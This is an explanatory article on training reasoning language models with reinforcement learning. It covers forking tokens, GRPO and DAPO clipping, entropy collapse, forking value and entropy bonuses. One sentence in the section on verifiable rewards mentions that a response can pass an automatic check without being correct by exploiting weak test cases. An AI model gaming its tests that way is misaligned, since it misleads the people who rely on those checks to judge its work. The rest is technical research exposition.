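# Entropy regularisation aimed at forking tokens in chain-of-thought reinforcement learning

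## What is a forking token, and how are reasoning models trained?

Entropy regularisation aimed at forking tokens is a family of methods for training language models to reason. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at most points in a worked solution the next token is nearly certain. At a minority of points several continuations are plausible, and the tokens at those points are called forking tokens. The methods concentrate training on these tokens, or try to keep several continuations likely there while leaving the rest of the text alone. Interest in this approach dates largely from June 2025, when *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argued that forking tokens account for nearly all of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning.

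### A reward for the right answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model generates it one token at a time, like any other text. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the sampler draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "2x = 8, so x =", almost all the probability is on "4", but after a full stop halfway through a hard problem, "So", "But", "Wait" and "Let" may each have a sizeable probability. The one drawn becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

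Reinforcement learning treats writing a response as a series of decisions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the policy, the question plus the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The reward normally arrives only when the response is complete. A solution may be thousands of tokens long, so thousands of decisions can share a single score.

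In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies that score. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models. Earlier methods used a learned reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In RLVR, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer for a mathematics problem and runs tests for code, but it does not grade the steps in between. Replacing the learned reward model removes its errors, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a response can still pass the check without being properly correct, for example by exploiting weak test cases.

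The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Researchers at DeepSeek started from a base model, skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written solutions, sampled 16 responses to each question and rewarded correct answers in the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The responses grew much longer, and partway through training the model abruptly began using the word "wait" more often when it went back over its own work.

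### One GRPO update in numbers

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. GRPO scores each response by comparing it with other responses to the same question.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to one problem and three of them are correct. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the group's mean reward is 0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.484. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

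- correct response: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
- wrong response: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

A positive advantage makes the update raise the probability of the tokens in that response, and a negative one makes it lower them. The three gains and the five losses cancel exactly, because the group's mean serves as the zero point. If only one response in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure would have counted −0.38, so a rare success gets a strong push. If all eight had been correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would teach nothing. (Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation, including the one that Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse.)

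GRPO then assigns the response's advantage, unchanged, to every token in it. In a correct response of 4,000 tokens, the token that introduced the decisive substitution gets +1.29, but so do the second half of the word "equation" and a false start that the model abandoned two lines later. In a wrong response, correct algebra gets −0.77 along with the error that led to the wrong answer. With enough samples, some of this noise averages out, because a token that appears equally often in correct and wrong responses is pushed both up and down. But GRPO does not distinguish the tokens that were real choices from the rest, and every method of targeting forks is an attempt to add that distinction.

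### Clipping

Sampling responses is slow, so trainers usually take several gradient steps on each batch. Wang and colleagues took 16. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, and the further it drifts, the less the old samples say about it. GRPO therefore tracks the importance ratio *r*, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and limits how far the ratio can profitably move. For one token with advantage *A*, the quantity to maximise is

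$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. The original GRPO sets both epsilons to the same value, commonly 0.2.

A token with a positive advantage contributes to the update until its probability has grown by 20 per cent, and one with a negative advantage contributes until its probability has shrunk by 20 per cent. Because the formula takes a minimum, these limits apply only when the probability has moved in the direction the advantage favours. A token that has moved the other way, such as one with a negative advantage whose probability has risen, still contributes in full, however large the change. GRPO then averages this quantity over the tokens of each response and over the responses in the group, and subtracts a penalty (the KL penalty) for diverging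 from a frozen reference copy of the model.

A percentage limit on increases in probability restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The first could rise to 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit has no effect on it. The second can rise only to 0.012. In DAPO's training, the tokens that reached the upper limit had probabilities below 0.2 on average. The limit therefore restrains the updates that would make an unusual but successful move more common.

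### What DAPO changes

DAPO is a modified version of GRPO and the baseline in much of the work on forking tokens. It addresses the problem above with clip-higher, which raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one round of training instead of 0.012, and the difference compounds over successive rounds. A token that reached the limit in every round would need 16 rounds to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let the updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

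DAPO makes four other changes to GRPO. Dynamic sampling removes zero-advantage groups by discarding questions that the model always or never gets right and sampling more until the batch is full. A token-level loss averages over all tokens in the group at once, so every token counts the same. Under GRPO's averaging, a token in a 10,000-token response counts a hundredth as much as a token in a 100-token response. Responses that exceed the length limit get a graded penalty instead of an abrupt one. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

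The developers added these pieces one at a time to the training of the base model Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO reached 30 per cent. Filtering out overlong responses raised accuracy to 36 per cent, clip-higher to 38, the graded length penalty to 41, the token-level loss to 42 and dynamic sampling to 50. The order of the additions affects how much each one appears to contribute, and the table reports only one training path, without repeats. Clip-higher added just 2 of the 20 points gained, and it matters here mainly for its effect on entropy.

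### Token entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If the vocabulary has *V* entries and the model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ᵥ at position *t*, the token entropy there is

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \ln p_j$$

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.056 nats. If the two tokens are equally likely, it is the logarithm of 2, or 0.693 nats. Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which would make the sampled text gibberish. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this maximum is about 11.9 nats.

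| Probabilities at the position | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.9987 and 0.0013 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 |
| four tokens at 0.25 each | 1.386 |

Wang and colleagues stress that "token entropy" is a property of the position, not of the word sampled there. The same word can appear at one position where it was the only sensible continuation and at another where it was one of five, and its token entropy will differ accordingly. A high-entropy position can also produce an ordinary word. Entropy alone doesn't determine the shape of the distribution. If one token has probability 0.9 and a hundred others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 0.79 nats, which is higher than for an even two-way choice, even though the same token is drawn nine times in ten.

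Wang and colleagues measured how entropy is distributed in real reasoning by collecting over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, as it answered the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Of these tokens, 50.64 per cent had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20 per cent exceeded 0.672 nats, which is roughly the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. They chose this 80th percentile as their threshold for a forking token, but the counts fall off smoothly enough that another cutoff would have been as defensible.

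They then averaged the entropy of each word over all its appearances, ignoring words that occurred 100 times or fewer, and looked at the hundred highest and the hundred lowest. At the top are words that join one piece of reasoning to the next:

- contrast or a change of course: "wait", "however", "unless"
- continuation or cause: "thus", "also", "since", "because"
- setting something up: "suppose", "assume", "given", "define"

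Word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions are at the bottom, where the preceding text leaves no real alternative. Most other words lie between the two groups and mix their functions. This picture is intuitive, and its resemblance to a person pausing before "however" no doubt helped the idea spread. But such word lists only show where the model's distribution is broad, not that the choice made there changes the answer.

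### Forks defined by their outcome

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed the Forking Tokens Hypothesis, which holds that replacing a single token with another the model might well have produced can lead to a very different outcome. They tested it on GPT-3.5 with seven tasks. For each question, they took one answer as the base path, replaced each token in turn with each reasonably probable alternative, and had the model complete the text many times. Then they compared the final answers. In one example, a factual question about an actress, the correct answer stayed the most likely one until the 34th token, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong name. Some forking tokens were content words, such as a year, while others were punctuation marks or spaces that a reader would not have identified as forks.

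In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied only solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They sampled 64 continuations from every token and defined the critical token as the first one from which none of the 64 reached the right answer and after which success stayed below 5 per cent. Such a token appeared in all 100 failed solutions by Llama-3-8B to problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and in 99 of 100 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In their leading example, every continuation from the token "owed" fails, but many succeed when it is replaced with "paid". The critical token differed from the error location marked by human annotators in 65 per cent of the GSM8K solutions and 87 per cent of the MATH ones.

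When Lin and colleagues blocked the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30 per cent of single attempts reached the right answer. Some improvement was bound to appear, because the success rate after a critical token is zero by definition. A follow-up, *Finding the Cracks* (2026), added a comparison with randomly chosen tokens. In 100 failed solutions, replacing critical tokens raised accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones, though the follow-up used a different method to find the critical tokens, which needed less computation.

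Wang and colleagues cite Lin's critical tokens as a close relative of their own forking tokens. Resampling 64 continuations at every position of a long solution would take too much compute during training, but measuring entropy adds almost none because the model already computes the whole distribution at each position. Wang and colleagues therefore use "fork" to mean a place where the next token is uncertain, rather than a place where the outcome turns, as Bigelow and colleagues do. In what follows, "forking token" has Wang and colleagues' sense, and whether such a token also affects the outcome is a separate question.

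### Entropy collapse

Trainers use the same quantity, averaged over all positions, to gauge exploration. In RLVR it tends to fall fast. DAPO's developers noticed this in their first GRPO runs, where the responses to some questions became nearly identical. When the policy becomes close to deterministic early in training, this is called entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Ganqu Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied it across eleven open models. According to a blog post on the work, the models had lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training.

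The GRPO arithmetic explains why trainers worry. The algorithm learns from differences within a group. If eight responses to a question are near copies, they are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and further training on that question changes nothing. A model that has stopped producing a certain line of attack can't get rewarded for it either. Cui and colleagues went as far as fitting a curve to the trade-off, which they give in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training library verl:

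$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here *R* is performance, *H* is average entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the run. On this curve, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a limit of *b* − *a* when *H* reaches zero.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found the same fall in entropy when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly and then levelled off. The responses grew less varied, and the model became overconfident. It assigned higher probability to both its right and wrong responses, and the gap between them narrowed. Clip-higher, with the upper clipping limit set to 0.28, prevented the collapse and made entropy rise. This fits the theory of Park and colleagues, in which the upper limit itself lowers entropy, so loosening it weakens that effect. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found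 that clip-higher, used together with dynamic sampling, also helped retain entropy in longer training runs.

However, the curve does not always hold. Jin and colleagues also ran a version that held entropy near its starting level throughout, and its accuracy kept rising and finished above that of the collapsed run. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which compares several algorithms, a method named GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0 per cent of MATH500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, compared with 77.2 per cent for DAPO. Low entropy is therefore a warning sign, but higher average entropy does not guarantee better reasoning. One reason may be that the average combines uncertainty at a word such as "however" with uncertainty in the middle of a number.

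### How results are scored, and three ways to aim

Avg@k, a common measure in this literature, is the average accuracy over *k* sampled responses to each problem. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes a single-attempt score by 3.3 percentage points. DAPO therefore reports avg@32, the average over 32 runs of the whole set. Repeated sampling reduces the noise in one trained model's score, but not the variation between training runs.

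Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of *k* responses solves. Computing it from exactly *k* samples is noisy, so evaluators draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and work out the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimate is unbiased, while the more obvious method of putting the observed accuracy into 1 − (1 − accuracy)ᵏ gives too low a value. For the earlier problem with three correct responses out of eight, avg@8 is 0.375, pass@2 is 0.64 and pass@4 is 0.93. A model that always gives the same correct answer to half the problems, and the same wrong answer to the rest, scores 50 per cent on both measures however large *k* gets. If a model has the same average but more varied answers, its pass@k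 rises with each further attempt. Researchers therefore usually use pass@k at large *k* to test whether training has preserved exploration, and avg@k to test whether the model has become more reliable.

Methods that target forking tokens change the training objective above in one of three ways. An entropy mask keeps the clipped term for the most uncertain tokens and sets it to zero for the rest. Wang and colleagues kept the top 20 per cent and reported scores equal to or better than those of DAPO on all tokens. Advantage shaping keeps every token in the update but varies *A* between tokens. For example, *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy-based term to *A*. A confined entropy bonus directly rewards token entropy, but only at positions that are already uncertain. It is restricted this way because the older practice of applying the bonus to every token performs poorly on reasoning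 models, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

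## Do uncertain tokens decide where the reasoning goes?

The case for targeting forking tokens rests on three claims: uncertain tokens look like decision points, changing them changes the answer, and training mostly changes these tokens. One claim can be true without the others. A model may be uncertain whether to write "so" or "therefore", but both words may lead to the same answer. Training may also change the probabilities at uncertain positions more simply because those at near-certain positions have little room to change.

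### What uncertain tokens look like

Separate groups agree that high-entropy tokens resemble decision points. Wang and colleagues found high entropy at connectives, as did Cheng and colleagues in *Reasoning with Exploration*. Cheng's group also found it where a model checks or corrects its own work, and in behaviours that the base model rarely shows. The result for rare behaviours is partly expected, since a model is more likely to produce something unusual where its probability is spread out.

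Only an experiment that changes the tokens can show whether the choice at such a point affects the answer.

### Changing the tokens

Wang and colleagues used one sampling temperature at uncertain positions, where the entropy exceeded 0.672 nats, and another everywhere else. Temperature divides the model's raw token scores (the logits) before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution and a value above 1 flattens it. They held one temperature at 1 while varying the other, and averaged the scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at uncertain positions than elsewhere. Raising it gave far better results at uncertain positions than elsewhere, where it could reduce the output to nonsense.

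Part of this result follows from how temperature rescales probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 choice into 69/31, but it turns 99/1 into 99.99/0.01, which leaves the sampled text almost unchanged. A temperature of 2 turns 60/40 into only 55/45, but it turns 99/1 into 91/9, so a token that was drawn once in a hundred times is now drawn once in eleven. Confident positions make up 80 per cent of the text, so these unlikely tokens soon accumulate. The experiment shows that added randomness has very different effects on the two groups of tokens, which matters for the design of entropy bonuses. But because the same temperature is a much stronger treatment for one group than for the other, the experiment doesn't show that a single uncertain token affects the answer more than a single confident one.

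A fairer comparison replaces equal numbers of tokens. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *EP-GRPO*, using a model described only as a GRPO-trained policy. They took 2,460 MATH problems that the model had answered correctly and identified the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each solution and the 5 per cent with the lowest. They then randomly replaced these tokens and checked the final answer. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy by over 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model can often repair a damaged routine step using the surrounding text, whereas an error at a decision point disrupts everything that follows.

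This is better evidence, but it compares two extremes. The bottom 5 per cent of tokens are probably word endings and pieces of formulas whose correct form is obvious from context, and the test skipped the 90 per cent in between. Every solution also started out correct, so accuracy could only fall, and the test can't show whether a different choice at an uncertain token would have corrected a failed solution.

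### Two models writing one solution

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure called cross-sampling, in which the base model Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning write each solution together. In the forward direction, the base model writes, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the two models' distributions for that token differ by more than a set threshold. In the reverse direction, the trained model writes and the base model supplies the tokens where they differ. The experiment measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when they have no token in common. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1.

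They used two trained versions, one from GRPO (the published model SimpleRL) and one from DAPO, and raised the number of permitted swaps until accuracy matched the other model's. The table counts only swaps that changed the token, and the accuracies are averages over 32 responses per problem.

| Trained version and test | Trained model's tokens in the base model's text | Base model's tokens in the trained model's text |
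|---|---|---|
| GRPO, AIME 2024 | 3.9% of tokens (38): accuracy from 8% to over 25% | 5.0% (29): from 26% to about 8% |
| GRPO, AIME 2025 | 1.5% (13): from 5% to over 14% | 4.7% (31): from 13% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 7.8% (280): from 8% to over 44% | 10.1% (173): from 45% to about 8% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 6.5% (230): from 5% to over 33% | 9.9% (181): from 32% to under 4.5% |

Swapping 38 tokens per response is enough to raise the base model to the level of the GRPO-trained one on AIME 2024, and swapping 29 is enough to undo the effect of training. Accuracy changed gradually as the swaps accumulated, and the first few already made a difference. Many of the swapped words would look interchangeable to a human reader. These results suggest that a long solution is sensitive to many small choices rather than a few dramatic turning points.

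As a control, Meng and colleagues also made swaps at random positions with the DAPO model on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose only slowly, so the position of a swap clearly matters. But the two models nearly agree at most positions, so a random swap often leaves the token unchanged, and the control included these swaps. Forcing a different token at each random position would have been a stricter test.

A bigger limitation for the argument about forking tokens is that the program chose its positions by disagreement between the models, not by entropy. The experiment shows that a small share of tokens accounts for the difference between a trained model and its base. Whether these are the uncertain tokens depends on where training changes the model.

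### Where training changes the model

Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO and had the final model write 16 responses to every question in six benchmarks. They then ran earlier versions of the model over the same text and found the fifth of token positions where each version was most uncertain. The base model and the final model, 1,360 steps apart, shared 86.67 per cent of these positions, whereas two unrelated rankings would share 20 per cent. The overlap with the base model was still about 93 per cent at step 800, fell to 87 per cent by step 864, and hardly changed after that.

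A model's uncertain positions are therefore largely in place before reinforcement learning begins. To see how much training alters the model at those positions, Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their entropy under the base model and measured the average change in entropy for each group. Entropy tended to rise more in groups where it started higher, while the entropy of confident tokens stayed nearly constant.

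However, entropy is a poor way to detect change where the model is confident. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and training reverses the two. The model now almost always writes the other token, but the entropy is 0.056 nats both before and after.

Comparing the distributions directly avoids this problem. On responses to AIME 2024, Meng and colleagues found that the divergence between the base and trained models was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for GRPO. They used distributions truncated for sampling, which hides any change at positions where both models give the same token a probability of at least 70 per cent, but the pattern held with the full distributions. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on written solutions changed noticeably more positions. Even where reinforcement learning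 changed the distribution substantially, it mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80 per cent of these cases for DAPO and over 90 per cent for GRPO.

The positions that hardly changed were mostly confident ones, as the claim predicts. The positions that changed a lot were mainly uncertain ones in the GRPO model, but in the DAPO model they also included positions where the base model had been confident. Meng and colleagues traced this to clip-higher by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with upper limits of 0.2 and 0.28. With the higher limit, a larger share of the strongly changed positions had low entropy in the base model. The claim that training changes mostly uncertain tokens is therefore weakest for DAPO, the usual baseline.

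Training updates would be somewhat concentrated on uncertain tokens even if those tokens played no special role in reasoning. An update that raises the log-probability of a token with probability *p* changes that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Yu and colleagues similarly note that the loss itself produces larger gradients for improbable tokens, whatever the algorithm. Training can therefore change uncertain positions most even if they don't account for most of what the model can learn from the reward.

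### The forking value

These experiments don't measure how much the choice at one position affects the answer. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure this in *CreditFilter* with what they call the forking value.

Let *V*ₜ be the chance that the current model, continuing from the text before token *t*, ends with a correct answer. At the first token this is simply the model's success rate on the question, *V*. At the end it is 1 or 0, because the answer is then either right or wrong. Write *Q*ₜ(*x*) for the chance of success once the model has also written the token *x*, and *π*ₜ(*x*) for the probability of that token. The chance before the draw is the average of the chances after it:

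$$V_t = \sum_x \pi_t(x)\,Q_t(x)$$

So a draw may raise or lower the chance of success, but on average it does neither. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The forking value is the variance of the step that the draw produces:

$$\nu_t = \sum_x \pi_t(x)\,\big(Q_t(x) - V_t\big)^2$$

Call the step that actually happens *δ*ₜ. The steps along a response add up to the whole distance from *V* to the final reward *R*, so their sum is *R* − *V*. Now square both sides and average over many responses to the question. The right-hand side becomes the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability *V* and 0 otherwise, which is *V*(1 − *V*). On the left, each squared step averages to the forking value at its position. The products of two different steps average to zero, because once the earlier step is known, the later one is still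 as likely to help as to hurt in the balanced sense above. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nu_t\Big] = V(1-V)$$

If the model solves a question three times in eight, the forking values of the tokens in a response add up to 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234, on average across responses. The total for a single response can differ. If the model always or never solves the question, the average total is zero, as are the question's advantages in GRPO.

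The forking value is also a product of two factors, *ν* = *Cκ*. The first is the fork probability,

$$C = 1 - \sum_x \pi(x)^2$$

which is the chance that two independent draws at the position give different tokens. The second, *κ*, is the fork consequence: half the average squared difference in the chance of success between two draws that do differ. The model's distribution gives *C* at no extra cost, but estimating *κ* requires many continuations.

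Zhao and colleagues also prove that *ν* is at most *C*/2, and that *C* is never greater than the entropy in nats. A position with almost no entropy therefore has almost no forking value, regardless of what each token would lead to. But a high-entropy position can also have no forking value.

### An example with two options

Suppose the model writes "Let" with probability 0.6 and "Since" with probability 0.4, and solves the problem 90 per cent of the time after "Let" and 40 per cent of the time after "Since".

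- The chance of success before the draw is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.
- The forking value is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06.
- The fork probability is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48 and the consequence is half of 0.5², or 0.125. Their product is again 0.06.

If this is the first token, the total variance for the response is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The choice of opening word accounts for 0.06 of that, and later tokens account for the other 0.15. The remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 after "Let" and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 after "Since", and the weighted average of the two is 0.15.

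| Probabilities | Chance of success after each | Entropy (nats) | Fork probability | Consequence | Forking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.48 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.673 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.0198 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 and 1 | 0.056 | 0.0198 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

The first two rows have the same entropy, just above the 0.672-nat threshold, so an entropy rule would treat them alike although only one affects the answer. The last row shows one way a decisive token can have low entropy. The model nearly always writes a token that makes the solution fail. Changing that token would correct every failed response, but the forking value is under 0.01 because the model so rarely makes the other choice. The forking value measures how much the outcome varies under the model's own sampling,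 not how much a better choice would improve it.

### Measuring it on Qwen3-8B-Base

To estimate the forking value, Zhao and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen3-8B-Base and ranked the tokens of each solution from most to least uncertain. They picked 24 positions across the ranking in each of 294 correct and 672 wrong solutions. At every position they branched on the token the model had written and its three most likely alternatives, let the model finish the solution eight times from each branch, and graded the answers, for a total of about 740,000 continuations. Eight attempts give only a rough success rate, and this noise would make the branches look more different than they are, so the estimator subtracts the variance due to chance.

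In correct responses, the most uncertain 10 per cent of tokens accounted for half of the forking value, and the most uncertain 20 per cent accounted for 68 per cent. In wrong responses, the most uncertain 20 per cent accounted for 63 per cent. The fork probability fell roughly exponentially from the most to the least uncertain tokens, halving about every 11 per cent of the tokens in correct responses and every 16 per cent in wrong ones.

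These figures support the link between uncertainty and outcome, but about a third of the forking value lies outside the top fifth. Individual forks also have modest effects. In the top 2.5 per cent of correct responses, the average forking value was 0.0039. Its square root is about 0.06, so the choice of token at such a position typically changes the chance of success by about 6 percentage points. In wrong responses the equivalent figure is about 3 points. This fits the gradual effect of swaps in cross-sampling better than the idea that a single word settles the answer.

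A second measurement used more compute to cover the top of the ranking in finer detail. It used 800 responses and 3.58 million continuations, 48 from each branch, and also sampled branches from the less likely tokens. The fork consequence was about six times higher in the top 0.25 per cent of tokens, roughly two per response, than between the top 2.5 and 20 per cent. From 0.5 to 2.5 per cent, it was about twice as high as in that lower range, where it was roughly flat. Beyond the top 20 per cent, the estimates were too noisy to read. Most of the concentration of forking value therefore comes from the fork probability, which depends only on the model's uncertainty. The choices themselves are markedly more consequential only at the very top.

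The measurement has some problems. For correct responses, the second method put 62 per cent of the forking value in the top fifth, close to the first method's 68, but for wrong responses it gave 82 per cent where the first gave 63. In the first method, the four branches covered only 69 per cent of the probability at the most uncertain positions of correct responses and 48 per cent in wrong ones. Its estimates also add up to 2.4 times *V*(1 − *V*) in correct responses and 3.0 times in wrong ones, although the identity fixes the average over all responses at exactly 1. Zhao and colleagues point out that an error of scale within each class doesn't change the shape of the profile. The relative shares are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute values.

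### Other models, and what follows for training

Zhao and colleagues repeated the four-branch measurement on seven more models, using 120 responses for each model except the largest, which had 60. The fork probability fell exponentially in all of them. It halved every 7 to 11 per cent of tokens in the six Qwen models, but every 27 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the exponential fits were exact, the top fifth of tokens would hold 72 to 86 per cent of the total fork probability in the Qwen models and 44 per cent in Llama. A 20 per cent cutoff therefore suits the Qwen models much better than Llama.

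These samples were too small to show reliably how the forking value changes with rank. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rank interval over which it halves could be anywhere from 5 per cent to more than 100 per cent, and for Qwen3-4B the fit didn't decline at all. In the post-trained Qwen3-8B, the model Wang and colleagues used for their word lists, the average forking value was no higher in the top 10 per cent of tokens (0.00031) than in the next 30 per cent (0.00034). The concentration of uncertainty is therefore well established across models, but the evidence that effect on the answer is also concentrated comes mainly from Qwen3-8B-Base.

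The forking value also does not show how well a model would learn from uncertain tokens alone, because it measures how outcomes vary while the model stays fixed. Training on one token changes weights that all positions share, so training on either forks or confident tokens can alter the other group. The profile also changes as the model learns. Zhao and colleagues later used it to weight tokens, and re-measured the fork probability during training. In correct responses, the fork probability became concentrated in fewer tokens, and by step 300 it halved with every 5 per cent of the ranking. In wrong responses it spread out, and at most checkpoints from step 250 onward it halved only about every 34 per cent.

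## Why does an entropy bonus on every token fail, and how can it be confined to forks?

Ordinary training drives a policy's entropy down. When the policy becomes deterministic too early, the standard remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the average token entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the quantity that training maximises. The bonus is common in other branches of reinforcement learning, but with language models it usually either has little effect or turns the output into gibberish.

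### Why training lowers entropy

The most widely used account comes from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which relates accuracy *R* to entropy *H* with the fitted curve *R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*, so accuracy rises as entropy falls. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The curve stayed the same when they replaced GRPO with two other algorithms.

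But the curve describes runs in which nobody intervened. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) controls entropy during training, and in its experiments performance improved once a run escaped collapse, peaked at an intermediate level of entropy and declined at higher levels. The curve therefore doesn't predict what will happen if entropy is held up artificially.

The explanation of the fall starts with a single position, where each token *x* has probability π(*x*). If an update changes the tokens' raw scores by small amounts Δ*z*(*x*), the entropy at that position changes by approximately

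$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{x\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(x),\ \Delta z(x)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens that were already likely receive the larger increases, and entropy then falls. The size of each change depends on the algorithm. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, Δ*z* is the learning rate η times the advantage *A*:

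$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{x\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(x),\ A(x)\big)$$

For the ordinary policy gradient, π(*x*)*A*(*x*) takes the place of *A*(*x*), so rare tokens count for less.

Suppose a fork has two continuations with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the likelier one has an advantage of +0.3 and the other −0.7. The covariance is 0.178, so with η at 0.1 the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.018 nats. Recomputing the entropy from the new probabilities, 0.72 and 0.28, gives the same result. If the rarer continuation is the better one, the signs reverse and entropy rises by about the same amount. Entropy therefore falls during training because the likelier continuation is, on average, the one that earns the reward.

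Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely tracked the entropy lost at each step. It was larger for easy questions, where the responses the model makes most likely are more often correct.

The formula assumes that each context has its own independent scores, but in a real model all contexts share weights. It also leaves out clipping. If rewards are random, the advantage is unrelated to a token's probability, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant. Park and colleagues found that entropy fell anyway in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that the estimate misses the interaction between clipping and entropy.

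### The tokens with the highest covariance

To use this result in training, Cui and colleagues give each sampled token *yᵢ* a covariance score:

$$c_i = \big(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\big)\,\big(A_i - \overline{A}\big)$$

The bars denote averages over all tokens in the batch. In Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step, the average score was 0.003, but the top 2 per cent of tokens averaged 1.385, the top 0.2 per cent 3.112 and the top 0.02 per cent 5.654. Cui and colleagues conclude that these outliers are the main cause of the collapse.

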